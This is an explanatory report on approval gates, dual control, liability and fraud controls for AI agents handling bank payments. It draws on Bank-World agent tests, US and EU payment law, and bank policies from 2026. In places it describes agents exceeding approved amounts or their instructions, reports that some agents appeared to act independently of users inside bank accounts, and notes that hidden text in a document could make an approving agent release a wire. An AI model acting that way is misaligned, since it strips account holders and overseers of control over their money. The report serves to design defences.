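An approval should apply to one exact payment. In the AI-GRACE design, the bank's customer gives an approval that specifies the payer, account, payee, amount, currency, date and the conditions under which the approval remains valid. The same details matter when the approver is a checker inside the bank.

| Detail | What could go wrong if the approval did not name it |
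|---|---|
| Payer | One company's money pays another company's bill |
| Paying account | The money comes out of an account reserved for payroll |
| Payee | The $4,000 goes to someone else |
| Amount | $4,000 becomes $40,000 |
| Currency | 4,000 dollars becomes 4,000 pounds |
| Date | The payment leaves a week early and overdraws the account |

The approval should include the payee's actual account number, not just a reference to the supplier's entry in the master data. Otherwise, someone could change the account number in that entry after approval, and the payment would still seem to match. A common way to detect changes is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from all the fields, at approval and again at release. If any field has changed, the codes will differ and the gate will block the payment.

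Approvals should also expire, because the facts the checker relied on can change. The supplier may cancel the invoice, or another department may pay it. Expiry at the end of the payment date is a reasonable starting point for a wire. A shorter period leaves less time for the facts to change but sends more payments back for a second review.

Each approval should work only once. If the supplier sends a second $4,000 invoice, that payment needs a new approval, even if only the date differs. The gate should mark the approval as used in the same database operation that starts the release. If it marks the approval later, two requests that arrive at the same moment could both pass while the approval is still unused, and the bank would pay twice.

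An approval should lapse if any detail changes, even when the change looks harmless. In five Bank-World attempts, Sol had approval to post a loan payoff of $33,973.81 but posted $33,953.34, which was $20.47 less. The smaller amount was correct. In at least one attempt, Sol had first quoted the payoff for April 14 instead of the April 11 settlement date. Rupawalla still counted all five as breaches because the manager had approved an exact amount, not a maximum.

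Asking for approval again is useful even though nobody overpaid, because the gate cannot distinguish a correction from a new mistake, and a payoff that is $20 too small can leave a loan open and accruing interest. At the earlier figure of $4 per review, asking again is cheap for a payment of this size. Where small changes are routine, the bank could let the checker explicitly choose to approve up to a stated maximum.

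The EU has a similar rule for customers' payments, known as dynamic linking. Under its second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally tie a customer's authentication of a remote electronic payment to a specific amount and payee. The directive's technical standards require the bank to make the customer aware of both, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes.

Dynamic linking covers only two of the six details in the table, the amount and the payee. It establishes that the customer agreed to pay that amount to that payee, but it does not require approval from a second, independent person. The standards also allow an exemption for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure, so a company cannot assume that its bank's corporate channel applies the rule.

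The EU standards also leave a gap for batches of payments. They require the code to match the total and the specified payees, but they do not mention each payee's share. In one Bank-World task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, they overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two by the same amount in total. Even if a checker had approved the correct split, an approval tied only to the total and the payees would have released the wrong one. A bank should therefore tie a batch approval to every line.

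Binding cannot correct a mistake that the checker has approved. In another Bank-World task, agents had to credit a customer for two merchant returns after deducting processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, leaving the customer $344.20 short in 23 of those attempts. Each entry looks reasonable on its own, so a checker who saw them one at a time might approve them all, and the gate would release them exactly as approved. The checker is more likely to notice the double charge if the screen shows related entries together.

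### When the bank does not know whether it has paid

Sometimes the bank sends a payment to the network and gets no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that treats the missing reply as a failure may submit the payment again, and a checker who sees the invoice marked unpaid may approve the second payment.

In the AI-GRACE design, a payment with an unclear outcome goes on hold until the bank has compared its records with the final result. The gate must also recognize a repeated request and refuse to send it as a new payment. This requires separate, durable records of what the agent attempted and what the bank committed. The agent's message that it has sent a payment is not enough, because the agent may be wrong.

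The same design blocks new payments if a required control or the record of actions becomes unavailable, so that a failure does not let payments through unchecked. However, a failure on payday may delay employees' wages. A bank therefore needs a manual procedure for urgent payments that requires two people with separate logins and that the agent has no permission to use.

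## Two approvals on wire transfers when an agent is one of the parties

An approval gate can confirm that two different logins approved a $50,000 wire, but not that two people reviewed it independently. If an AI agent uses one of the logins, the bank and its corporate customer need to know whether two independent parties are still approving the wire. They also need to know who bears the loss if the money goes to a thief, which in the United States depends partly on what they agreed about approvals.

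### How US law assigns the loss

When a company orders a wire online, its bank cannot see who is typing. The company and the bank therefore agree on a security procedure that the bank uses to verify that orders come from the company, such as passwords, a code from a device or dual authorization. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a 1989 model law that the states have enacted, sets out who pays when the procedure fails. It was written for transfers between businesses, and a separate federal law covers most electronic payments by consumers.

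Suppose a company insists that it never sent a wire. Under sections 202 and 203, the loss depends on up to three questions:

1. Did the company authorize the order, or does the law of agency bind the company to it? If so, the company bears the loss.
2. If not, had the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and can the bank prove that it followed the procedure and the company's written instructions in good faith? If not, the bank must refund the money.
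3. If so, can the company prove that the order did not come from anyone it had trusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through its systems or through information it controlled? If it can, the bank bears the loss. Otherwise the company does.

The second question is usually the important one. Under the Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order that meets its conditions is "effective as the order of the customer, whether or not authorized". A company rarely avoids the loss on the third question, because thieves tend to steal passwords from the company's own computers or employees, and it makes no difference whether the company was careless.

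To be commercially reasonable, a procedure has to be reasonable for the particular bank and customer, but it does not have to be the best available. A judge considers what the customer wanted, what the bank knew about the customer's usual payments, what alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use.

### How Choice Escrow lost $440,000

Choice Escrow was a Missouri company that held buyers' money until their property purchases closed. In November 2009, one of its underwriters warned it about thieves who used viruses to steal bank passwords. Choice asked its bank, BancorpSouth, whether it could limit foreign wires. The bank said it could not block only foreign wires, and recommended dual control, with a separate login for the second user.

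Choice had already declined dual control and signed a waiver, and it now declined again. A director explained that one employee was often alone in the office, so dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words". Choice had also turned down a daily limit on wires.

A virus later gave a thief an employee's login and a way to imitate that employee's computer. On March 17, 2010, the thief ordered a $440,000 wire to Cyprus, and BancorpSouth sent it. Choice sued after attempts to recover the money failed.

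In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the bank in an opinion by Judge Wollman. Under Article 4A, a commercially reasonable procedure that the customer refused still counts in the bank's favor if the customer agreed in writing to be bound by orders that passed the procedure it chose instead. The court therefore gave the bank credit for offering dual control, although Choice had refused it.

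Choice also argued that a reasonable procedure must include a person at the bank who reviews every order for irregularities. Wollman rejected this because Article 4A contains no such requirement. The court revived the bank's claim for legal fees, so Choice could end up paying more than the $440,000. According to Justia's summary, *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the contract's fee clause was consistent with Article 4A.

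A company that waives dual authorization so that its AI agent can send wires unattended would take a similar risk. So would a company that keeps dual authorization but gives one agent both logins, which is much like the password sharing that Choice mentioned.

### What the law leaves to contract and custom

The duty to obtain two approvals on a wire usually comes from the bank's contract with the company or from the company's own payment policy. Article 4A does not require two approvals, but it gives banks a reason to offer them, because a bank that offers a reasonable procedure and follows it can shift fraud losses to the customer.

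US examiners encourage dual approval but do not require it. In 2011 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, issued guidance that listed dual customer authorization through different devices as an effective control. Its 2021 guidance replaced that document and recommends several layers of security, but imposes no new requirements. It covers logins for software as well as people, so a bank should authenticate its agent too. The guidance does not address whether an AI agent can be one of the two approvers.

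Judges consider what similar banks generally do. If most banks began requiring a person to approve each large wire, a bank that accepted approvals from two agents would find it harder to defend its procedure as reasonable. Its procedure could become easier to defend if agent approvals became common.

The bank also can't make a business customer liable for every unauthorized wire by adding a sentence about AI agents to its terms. The heading of the Michigan Legislature's *440.4702 Authorized payment order*, its version of section 202, includes "agreement to vary rights and obligations prohibited". The bank and the company can still choose the security procedure, and the bank can agree in writing to bear more of the loss.

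### Two logins are not always two people

In February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth about $951 million in the name of Bangladesh Bank. Bangladesh Bank is the country's central bank and kept an account at the New York Fed. The New York Fed blocked 30 of the orders and paid the other five, worth $101 million. Of that, $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines and $20 million to Sri Lanka. The $20 million came back after a misspelled payee name made a bank suspicious.

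The orders travelled over SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and the New York Fed said SWIFT had fully authenticated them. SWIFT later said that in such attacks, thieves break into a bank's systems, obtain valid credentials for operators who can create and approve messages, and impersonate those operators. Software that requires a different login for each step would record a maker and a checker, even though the same intruders were acting as both.

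SWIFT responded with a set of security controls for the institutions on its network. Some are mandatory, including separation of duties and multi-factor authentication, and each institution must attest every year to whether it complies. The controls are conditions of using SWIFT, not laws. They protect the bank's own connection to the network and do not cover whether a company's treasurer may lend a login to an agent.

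The theft suggests that a practical test for an agent is whether one break-in could give someone control of both approvals. This may be possible if the maker's agent and the checker's login are on the same computer, even if two honest employees use them.

### An agent in each role

The table covers wrong or fraudulent wires from US business accounts when the bank followed a reasonable security procedure. No US court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI agent in any of these four roles, so the last two columns apply general rules to new facts.

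| Who acts | Are there two independent parties? | Is the order authorized? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent prepares, a person approves | Yes, if that person did not direct the agent | Yes, if the person has authority to approve it | The company |
| A person prepares, an agent approves | Only if the preparer cannot influence the agent | Probably, but unclear if the agent breaks its instructions | The company |
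| Two agents with one owner prepare and approve | No | Unclear if the owner may not pay alone | The company, unless the bank knew of the arrangement and a court held that against it |
| An agent uses an employee's login | Only if someone else controls the other login | Unclear if the agent exceeds its instructions | The company, with the same exception |

The first arrangement is the safest, but it can halve the number of people who see a wire. At BancorpSouth, the user who submitted the wire was one of the two required users. If an agent submits it instead, only one person sees it. A bank that wants two people to approve a $50,000 wire has to require two human approvals after the agent submits it.

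The law is also clearest here. A treasurer with authority who approves a wire has authorized it, even if a forged invoice fooled both the agent and the treasurer. The company bears the loss and has to pursue the thief. Section 205 has an exception for some errors, such as duplicate payments. If the company and the bank had agreed on a procedure to detect these errors, and only the company followed it, the bank may bear the loss.

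When a person prepares a wire and an agent approves it, the approval is independent only if that person can't control the agent's decision. A clerk who can edit the agent's instructions can use it to approve their own wires. So can a clerk who supplies every document the agent reads, if hidden text in one of them can make the agent approve the wire. Whether an agent's judgment is good enough for it to be a checker is a separate problem.

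The company would probably have to honor the agent's approval. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of agency law*, an influential summary of court-made rules, treats a computer program as its user's tool, even when the program malfunctions in ways nobody foresaw. On that view, a company that lets software approve wires is responsible for the software's mistakes. But the Restatement dates from 2006, and a court might hesitate to apply it to an agent that disregarded an explicit limit. US laws on electronic contracts recognize agreements made by software, but they exclude matters that Article 4A governs.

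The contract could also require approval by two individuals, in which case using an agent as one of them would breach it. The bank may still be protected if it had no way to know that an agent gave one of the approvals. Under the newer wording in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a bank has to meet its own obligations under the security procedure. If the company was responsible for having two people approve, its failure to do so would not count against the bank.

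Two agents with the same owner do not provide dual control, even if they have different names, logins and models. A dishonest administrator who controls both agents could use them to give both approvals, and a thief could do the same by taking over that administrator's login. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of taking over any one person's login in a year. If two people must approve and the risks to them are independent, the chance of taking over both logins is 0.25 percent. If one administrator's login controls both agents, the chance is 5 percent, 20 times as high.

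If the owner is allowed to send wires alone, the order is authorized. If the company's policy requires two people, the owner may have exceeded their authority, but the company would probably still bear the loss because the order passed the agreed procedure. The company's best argument would be that the bank knew one person controlled both agents. A judge has to consider what the bank knew about the customer's circumstances, and might find that accepting two such logins was not reasonable for that customer. The contract could avoid this dispute by naming each agent's owner and requiring a person other than the owner to approve.

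Banks have the most difficulty detecting an agent when it uses an employee's login. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. A wire transfer may still involve two parties if the agent has only the clerk's login and the treasurer approves separately.

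An order within the employee's instructions and authority is authorized. If the agent exceeds them, for example by paying $50,000 when the employee asked for $5,000, the company could argue that it never authorized the extra $45,000. The bank would reply that the order passed the agreed procedure. The company would struggle with the third question under Article 4A because its own employee gave the agent the login.

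UK and EU law leaves similar gaps. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), the current rules do not explicitly provide for authentication started by a non-human, and no guidance settles who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. The law firm suggests giving agents tokens with limited duration and scope instead of a person's actual credentials. A company could use such a token to let an agent prepare wires but not approve them. Freshfields also suggests that financial institutions share the risk with agent developers by contract.

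Liability is different when the agent belongs to the bank. If a company correctly orders a $5,000 wire and the bank's agent sends $50,000, the company owes only $5,000 under section 303 of Article 4A. The bank has to recover the other $45,000 from the recipient. If the agent sends the money to the wrong payee, the company owes nothing. The bank therefore has more reason to have an independent person approve wires from its own agent than from a customer's agent.

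### Why large banks blocked outside agents in October 2026

Large US banks acted without waiting for courts to settle these questions. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not allow just any outside agent into its systems because that was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *You don’t want rogue agents*, 2026). The bank's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called sharing credentials with agents insecure (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). The executives also said that customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials did something they did not want.

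Bank of America's reason for limiting agents' access is closer to dual authorization. It said on October 14 that a person should approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The bank is limiting access while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes, and it wants to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money an agent has moved. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in or carry out transactions on its digital banking platforms, and says this protects customers' accounts and information. Charles Schwab has a similar policy and blocks Meta's Muse agent dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS.

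Unnamed sources in Mills (2026), *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, said some agents had appeared to act independently of users' instructions inside customer accounts at major banks. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, so the article is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the banks have difficulty telling authorized agents from rogue ones, which would also make it hard to establish who authorized a disputed payment.

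The banks have a commercial motive too. Agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. According to Albu, Apollo's chief economist estimated that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo close to $50 billion a year to pay 3 percent on their $1.6 trillion in non-interest-bearing deposits. The security concerns may still be valid, but this motive is a reason not to treat the policies as a neutral judgment about how reliable agents are.

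Bank of America has since emailed customers to ask them not to share their logins with AI assistants. Customers who do could be responsible for the results, subject to consumer protection law (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). By late November, other major banks were giving similar warnings (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). These warnings state the banks' position, and a court could disagree. According to Albu, officials also think the law may need to clarify how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

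Most of these announcements concern consumer accounts, so a company should ask its bank whether the same rules apply to its corporate channel. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. The standard could help a bank distinguish an agent from the treasurer whose login the agent would otherwise use. The bank and the company would still have to agree on whether the agent counts as one of the two approvers.

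## Instant payments that cannot be called back

Two independent approvals protect a payment only if both come before the bank sends the money. On an instant payment network, the money normally reaches the payee within seconds, at any hour, and the sending bank cannot take it back. An AI agent can propose such a payment at night, when no checker is at work.

The United States has two of these networks: FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs, and RTP, which belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. SEPA Instant is a European scheme for payments in euros. Pay.UK runs the UK's Faster Payments.

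| Network | Limit per payment | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| FedNow | $10 million | Seconds |
| RTP | $10 million | Seconds |
| SEPA Instant | None set by the scheme | Nine seconds at most |
| Faster Payments | £1 million | Usually seconds; a payer who is online learns the result within 15 seconds |

The limits have risen quickly. RTP began with a limit of $25,000 (The Clearing House, *Breaking Barriers*, 2025) and went from $1 million to $10 million on February 9, 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *RTP network to raise individual transaction limit to $10M*, 2024). FedNow made the same increase that November (Federal Reserve, *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million*, 2025). The SEPA instant scheme no longer has a maximum, although banks may set their own (European Payments Council, *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*). The UK limit is £1 million, and banks may set lower ones (Pay.UK, *Transaction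 limits*).

A payment is final once the sender can no longer undo it without someone else's cooperation. On FedNow, this happens when the service records the debit and credit in the banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026). A UK bank loses control earlier, because under Pay.UK's *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026) it cannot revoke or recall a payment after sending it to the central system. UK banks normally settle with each other only three times per banking day, but this delay gives the sender no chance to stop the payment because the payee does not have to wait for settlement.

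### What a bank can ask for afterwards

After a mistake, the sending bank can ask for the money back. On FedNow, it should ask within 60 days of settlement, or later if it is reporting fraud. The receiving bank can return all of the money, part of it or none. The Federal Reserve strongly recommends that it answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. RTP payments are also irrevocable, and *The Evolution of Bank Payments* (2024) describes a process for banks to contact each other about returning funds sent in error.

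The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) compares SEPA Instant's two procedures for requesting the return of a payment. In the first, a recall, the sending bank has ten business days to make the request for a duplicate or technical error, and 13 months for fraud. The payee's bank can agree to a recall without asking the payee if the law or an agreement with the payee allows it. The second procedure covers a wrong account number or amount. The payer has 13 months to make this request, and only the payee can accept it. In both procedures, the payee's bank has 15 business days to answer and must refuse if the payee has not replied by then.

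If an agent pays the same invoice twice, the bank can therefore recover the money more easily than if the agent misreads the amount. When the agent overpays because it misread the amount, the bank depends on the payee to return the excess. A regular supplier will probably do so to keep a customer, but a thief will not.

The UK has a process for trying to recover payments sent to the wrong account, and another for a bank that has sent many payments in error. The second could help after an agent misreads a batch of invoices.

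### Why approval has to come before submission

A FedNow payment that an agent proposes goes through six steps:

1. The agent proposes the payment and the approval gate holds it. No clock is running, so the checker can take a minute or all night.
2. The checker approves, and the bank submits the payment to FedNow. The payment now has to finish before a timeout clock expires.
3. FedNow checks the message, including its signature and amount, and passes it to the receiving bank.
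4. The receiving bank accepts or rejects it. If the bank does not answer in time, FedNow rejects the payment.
5. FedNow records the debit and credit, and the payment is final.
6. The receiving bank makes the money available to the payee within a few seconds.

A human review fits only in the first step. FedNow also rejects payments dated in the future, so a bank cannot submit a payment tonight and have the network hold it until morning. The receiving bank can accept a payment without crediting the payee while it investigates, but the sending bank cannot count on that.

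SEPA Instant leaves even less room for review because its clock starts when the payer's bank receives the order, before the bank submits anything to the network. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the 2025 rulebook cut the scheme's processing stages from 10, 20 and 25 seconds to 5, 7 and 9. A three-minute review would take 20 times the nine seconds allowed. EU law sets a limit of ten seconds, and a bank that misses it must immediately restore the payer's account. A company that wants a second person to approve its agent's payments should therefore get that approval before the bank receives the order. If the approval happens in the bank's own online channel, the contract should state that the order counts as received only when the last approver has acted.

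Under the FedNow procedures, a sending bank that receives no confirmation should wait at least 25 seconds from the message's timestamp before asking what happened. If FedNow cannot find the message, the bank can resend it with the same identification number. FedNow checks that each number is unique to avoid processing the same message twice. An agent that created a new payment with a new number would bypass that protection.

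### The IMF note on irrevocable payments

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) recommends a similar order for these steps. The note, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published on April 24, says the main risk is letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. A language model can produce different outputs from the same request, whereas a payment network follows fixed rules and its result is final. The note therefore recommends letting agents plan and propose payments, using fixed rules to decide whether a payment may go ahead, and keeping agents out of settlement.

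Davidovic and Tourpe also say that high-value or high-risk payments should require human approval or intervention. They want ways to interrupt an agent before settlement, since errors may be impossible to reverse afterward. But they warn that human review is not enough by itself, particularly when decisions are rushed or many failures happen at once. Citing the Bank of England, they also note that waiting for approval could increase liquidity risk and make hedging less effective. For example, a treasury agent that moves money to cover a shortfall may do more harm by waiting than by sending slightly too much.

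The note is a conceptual analysis, and the views in it are not necessarily the IMF's. It contains no experiment comparing payments with and without human approval, so it is better evidence for the order of the controls than for any particular threshold.

### Five ways to make room for a check

A person can approve some payees and amounts in advance. For example, a treasurer might let the agent pay the cash-machine firm up to $50,000 a month by instant payment. This suits regular suppliers and urgent payments that the company can foresee. It doesn't speed up legitimate payments to new payees, and the agent could still pay an approved supplier for work that was never done.

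A lower payment limit for agents reduces the possible loss from any one payment. FedNow lets banks set limits on the value and frequency of payments for each customer segment, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. But a limit on a whole segment could also restrict the people who work for those customers. A limit on the agent's own login, enforced at the approval gate, applies only to the agent.

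The bank could also send doubtful payments through a slower network, if that network allows more time to correct mistakes. RBS tells customers that they cannot recall a misdirected Faster Payment, unlike one sent through Bacs, the UK's batch system. CHAPS, which handles large UK payments, is slower than Faster Payments but would be a poor choice because its payments are also irrevocable. US wires have the same problem. The automated clearing house (ACH), which processes US payments in batches, is better because its rules allow reversals for certain errors, such as duplicates and wrong amounts, within five banking days, although the money may be gone before the reversal.

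Delaying a payment before submission gives someone time to stop it while still using the fast network. Pay.UK's principles allow banks to hold a small percentage of payments for fraud or money laundering checks before sending them. Some UK banks also deliberately delay the first payment to a new account, according to Stripe's *How Faster Payments in the UK works*.

UK law gives banks more time to make a payment than the network needs. A bank normally has until the end of the business day after it receives an order to get the money to the payee's bank. Since October 30, 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let it wait until the end of the fourth business day in some cases. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. If it receives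 an order on a Wednesday, it could hold the payment until the following Tuesday, assuming no public holidays. A forged invoice might justify that delay, but an agent's misreading of a genuine invoice would not, because nobody has committed fraud. The checker would have to find that mistake within the ordinary deadline.

The fifth option is to check that the payee's name matches the account. Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer this check, called verification of payee, before a customer authorizes a transfer. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 9, 2027 (Finextra, *Europe’s Instant Payments Regulation and the 9 October deadline, explained*, 2025). The UK's version, Confirmation of Payee, also checks whether the account is personal or business. On FedNow, a bank can send a deposit of up to $1 to verify an account before the full payment. If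 the payee only has to report the amount received, the test shows that they control the account but not who they are, so a thief could also pass it.

The EU check only warns the payer, who may still make the payment. An agent may dismiss a warning that no person sees, so the approval gate should send any mismatch to a person. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch, so a company whose agent sends payment files should confirm that it has not opted out.

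The name has to come from a reliable source, such as the purchase order. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, they may match each other.

### A $9,000 payment at 11 p.m.

Suppose an agent at a US company proposes a $9,000 instant payment to a new payee at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday. The next checker starts work at 8 a.m. For illustration, assume that 2 percent of such payments are wrong, that the company recovers 10 percent of the money from a wrong instant payment, and that the checker catches 70 percent of wrong payments. If the company sends the payment at once, the expected loss is 0.02 × $9,000 × 0.9, or $162.

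| Response | Delay | Money that can leave before a person looks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | Seconds | $9,000 | $162.00 |
| Check the name, then send if it matches | Seconds | $9,000 | $81.00 |
| Pay only pre-approved payees without review | 9 hours | $0 | $48.60 |
| Require review above a $2,000 ceiling | 9 hours | $0 | $48.60 |
| Review in the morning, then send by ACH | About a day and a half | $0 | $32.40 |
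| Wait 10 hours, then send unless someone objects | 10 hours | $9,000 | $105.30 |

The name-check figure assumes that half of the wrong payments have a mismatched name. The ACH figure assumes that the company recovers 40 percent of the money from a wrong payment. The last row assumes a 50 percent chance that someone looks during the wait.

The automatic delay does worse than the name check, even though it takes ten hours longer, because half the time nobody uses those hours. A delay is much more useful if it holds the payment until someone approves it.

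Both the pre-approved list and the ceiling send this payment to the morning checker. If the agent split it into five payments of $1,800, a ceiling without a cumulative limit would let all $9,000 leave overnight, but the list would still stop every payment because the payee is new.

Holding the payment until morning reduces the expected loss by $113.40. After paying $4 for a review, the company gains about $109, so it should wait unless a nine-hour delay would cost more than that. Most supplier invoices can wait. If a payment can't, the company could call an approver at night, which costs more than an ordinary review but takes minutes instead of hours.

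Switching to ACH after the review would save another $16.20 but take about a day longer, which may be worthwhile if the invoice is not due until Friday. Otherwise, it is probably best to run the name check at 11 p.m., show the checker the result at 8 a.m., and send the approved payment over the instant network, where it would arrive a few minutes after eight.

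## Changes to payee and customer records

If someone has already put a thief's account number in a supplier's record, a checker can compare a payment with the invoice and the record, find that everything matches, and still send the money to the thief.

Suppose a fraudster persuades the bank to replace the account number of the firm that services its cash machines. The next $48,000 payment goes to the fraudster, as does every later one until somebody notices. Each payment passes approval because the approval gate compares the account number at release with the one the checker approved, and both are the same false number. A rule that requires a person to review new payees doesn't apply because the bank has paid this firm for years, and a list of pre-approved payees doesn't help because the firm is on it. Each completed payment also makes the false number look more established to the next checker.

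The bank can partly close this gap by tracking the age of the account number as well as the age of the payee. A supplier that has been on record for ten years but whose account number was added three days ago should count as a new payee.

### The scale of invoice and email fraud

UK banks call this an invoice or mandate scam. The criminal often breaks into an email account, poses as a supplier and claims that its bank details have changed. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), victims lost £41.3 million in 2,305 cases in 2025. Both figures are the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, attributes this to investment in prevention and customer education.

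Businesses lost £28 million of that total, or about £23,000 per case. They got back only 38 percent, compared with 71 percent for personal customers. One likely reason is that the UK's mandatory reimbursement rules cover individuals, charities and the smallest businesses, but not larger companies.

US losses are much larger. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, up 10 percent from 2024. This category also includes frauds other than changed supplier accounts, such as false wire instructions sent to home buyers, so the US and UK totals are not comparable.

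The FBI can sometimes get a bank to freeze stolen money. In 2025, it helped freeze 58 percent of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents of all kinds. The share across all complaints is probably lower, because these were only the cases in which the FBI started the freezing process. Luck can matter too. In April 2025, an Oregon city government wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account that the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze a month earlier. Because of that request, the receiving bank questioned the wire, and the sending bank issued a recall.

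### What US rules now require

Since June 19, 2026, every business that sends ACH payments has had to look for this kind of fraud. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, first applied the requirement to sending banks and the largest senders on March 20, then removed the volume thresholds (ePayResources, *Payments Industry News*). Nacha used to concentrate on criminals who pull money out of accounts without permission, but it now considers fraud that results in victims sending money a more significant threat (Nacha, 2026).

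Nacha's rules cover payments made under "false pretenses", meaning that someone obtained the payment by misrepresenting who they were, whom they acted for or who owned the account. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* lists email compromise and the impersonation of suppliers and employees as examples. A business must have processes "reasonably intended to identify" such payments and must review those processes at least once a year.

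Nacha lets each business choose its processes, but suggests controls on changes to suppliers' and employees' payment information. *Tips for Originators to Comply with the 2026 Risk Management Rules* (Bennett, 2025) recommends dual control, account validation and confirming each change through a different channel from the one used to request it. UniBank, a US bank, tells its corporate customers to adopt dual control "where appropriate".

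The new rules allow a company to monitor payments after sending them, so a company could comply and still find every fraud too late. The rules also do not change liability under Article 4A or cover wires. Wires and ACH payments together made up 86 percent of the transactions that victims of email compromise reported to the FBI, but the FBI does not separate the two, so it is unclear how much of this fraud the rules cover.

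### Checking the change itself

A bank should treat a change to a payee's record as an action with its own maker and checker. The maker enters the new account number, and the gate keeps the old one in force until a different person approves the change.

The checker should see the old and new values side by side, along with the request that prompted the change. If the screen shows only the new record, the checker sees a valid account number at a real bank and has no reason to question it. With both values, the checker can easily see that a local supplier has moved its account abroad, or that its phone number and account number are changing on the same day.

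The second person checking a change needs evidence from a different source than the first, which a callback can provide. Bennett argues that a fraudster may get past one person but will have difficulty tricking two. That is too optimistic if both people read the same forged email.

In a callback, an employee phones the supplier on a number that the bank held before the request arrived. The employee cannot rely on a number in the request email or on an incoming call, because either may come from a fraudster. The employee should ask the supplier to read out its account number, because a busy bookkeeper may just say yes if the employee reads it out and asks whether it is right.

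A fraudster can defeat a callback by changing the phone number on file first and asking to change the account number a month later. The bank should protect phone numbers as strictly as account numbers, confirm any new phone number by calling the old one, and keep using the old one for callbacks for a period such as 90 days.

A cooling-off period delays the first payment to a new account number, perhaps by ten business days. The delay helps mainly by giving the supplier time to object after the bank notifies it through its old contact details. If a fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox, an emailed notice will reach only the fraudster, so the bank should also send a letter or call. A supplier who really has changed banks may have to wait for its money, but the bank could pay into the old account if it is still open, or shorten the wait after a successful callback.

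Finally, nobody who made or approved the change should approve the first payment that uses it. Otherwise, a dishonest clerk who gets a false account number past one careless colleague can approve the payment too. The gate can enforce this by looking up who last changed the record. If an agent made the change, the gate should also exclude whoever directed the agent.

### Customers' addresses, phone numbers and signatories

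Changes to a customer's own details can lead to account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of the account. If the bank accepts a false phone number, it sends one-time codes to the criminal, who can use them to reset the password, add a payee and empty the account. If it accepts a false address, it may mail the criminal a replacement card. If it adds the criminal as a signatory, a person authorized to approve a company's payments, the criminal can give one of the two approvals on a wire, and the log will still show that two authorized people approved it.

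The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million. Not all of these involved changed records, and the FBI's warning about account takeover is about criminals who pose as bank support staff. A single takeover can involve 50 or more ACH transfers to accounts at several banks at once, so a bank that reacts to the first may be too late to stop the others.

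Much the same controls apply to changes in customer records, but the bank has to avoid locking out honest customers who have moved house. For a few days after a change of phone number, it could let the customer pay existing payees but not add new ones or raise limits. It should send notices to the old phone number and address as well as the new ones. When a request adds a signatory, the bank should call an existing signatory who did not submit it.

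A callback to the old number is impossible if the customer has lost the phone, and unsafe if a criminal has moved the number to another device, which is known as SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025. In either case, the bank needs other evidence, such as an identity document that the customer shows in a branch.

Some edits need less care. An agent could correct a misspelled street name automatically, with later review, if software outside the agent confirms that the address still refers to the same place.

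### One agent, three duties

In a company with well-separated duties, one employee receives the supplier's request, another updates the record and a third prepares the payment, but an AI agent may do all three. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (October 2026) argues that the biggest risk from a finance agent is its authority, not its tendency to make things up. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can undo decades of financial controls by combining those powers in one identity.

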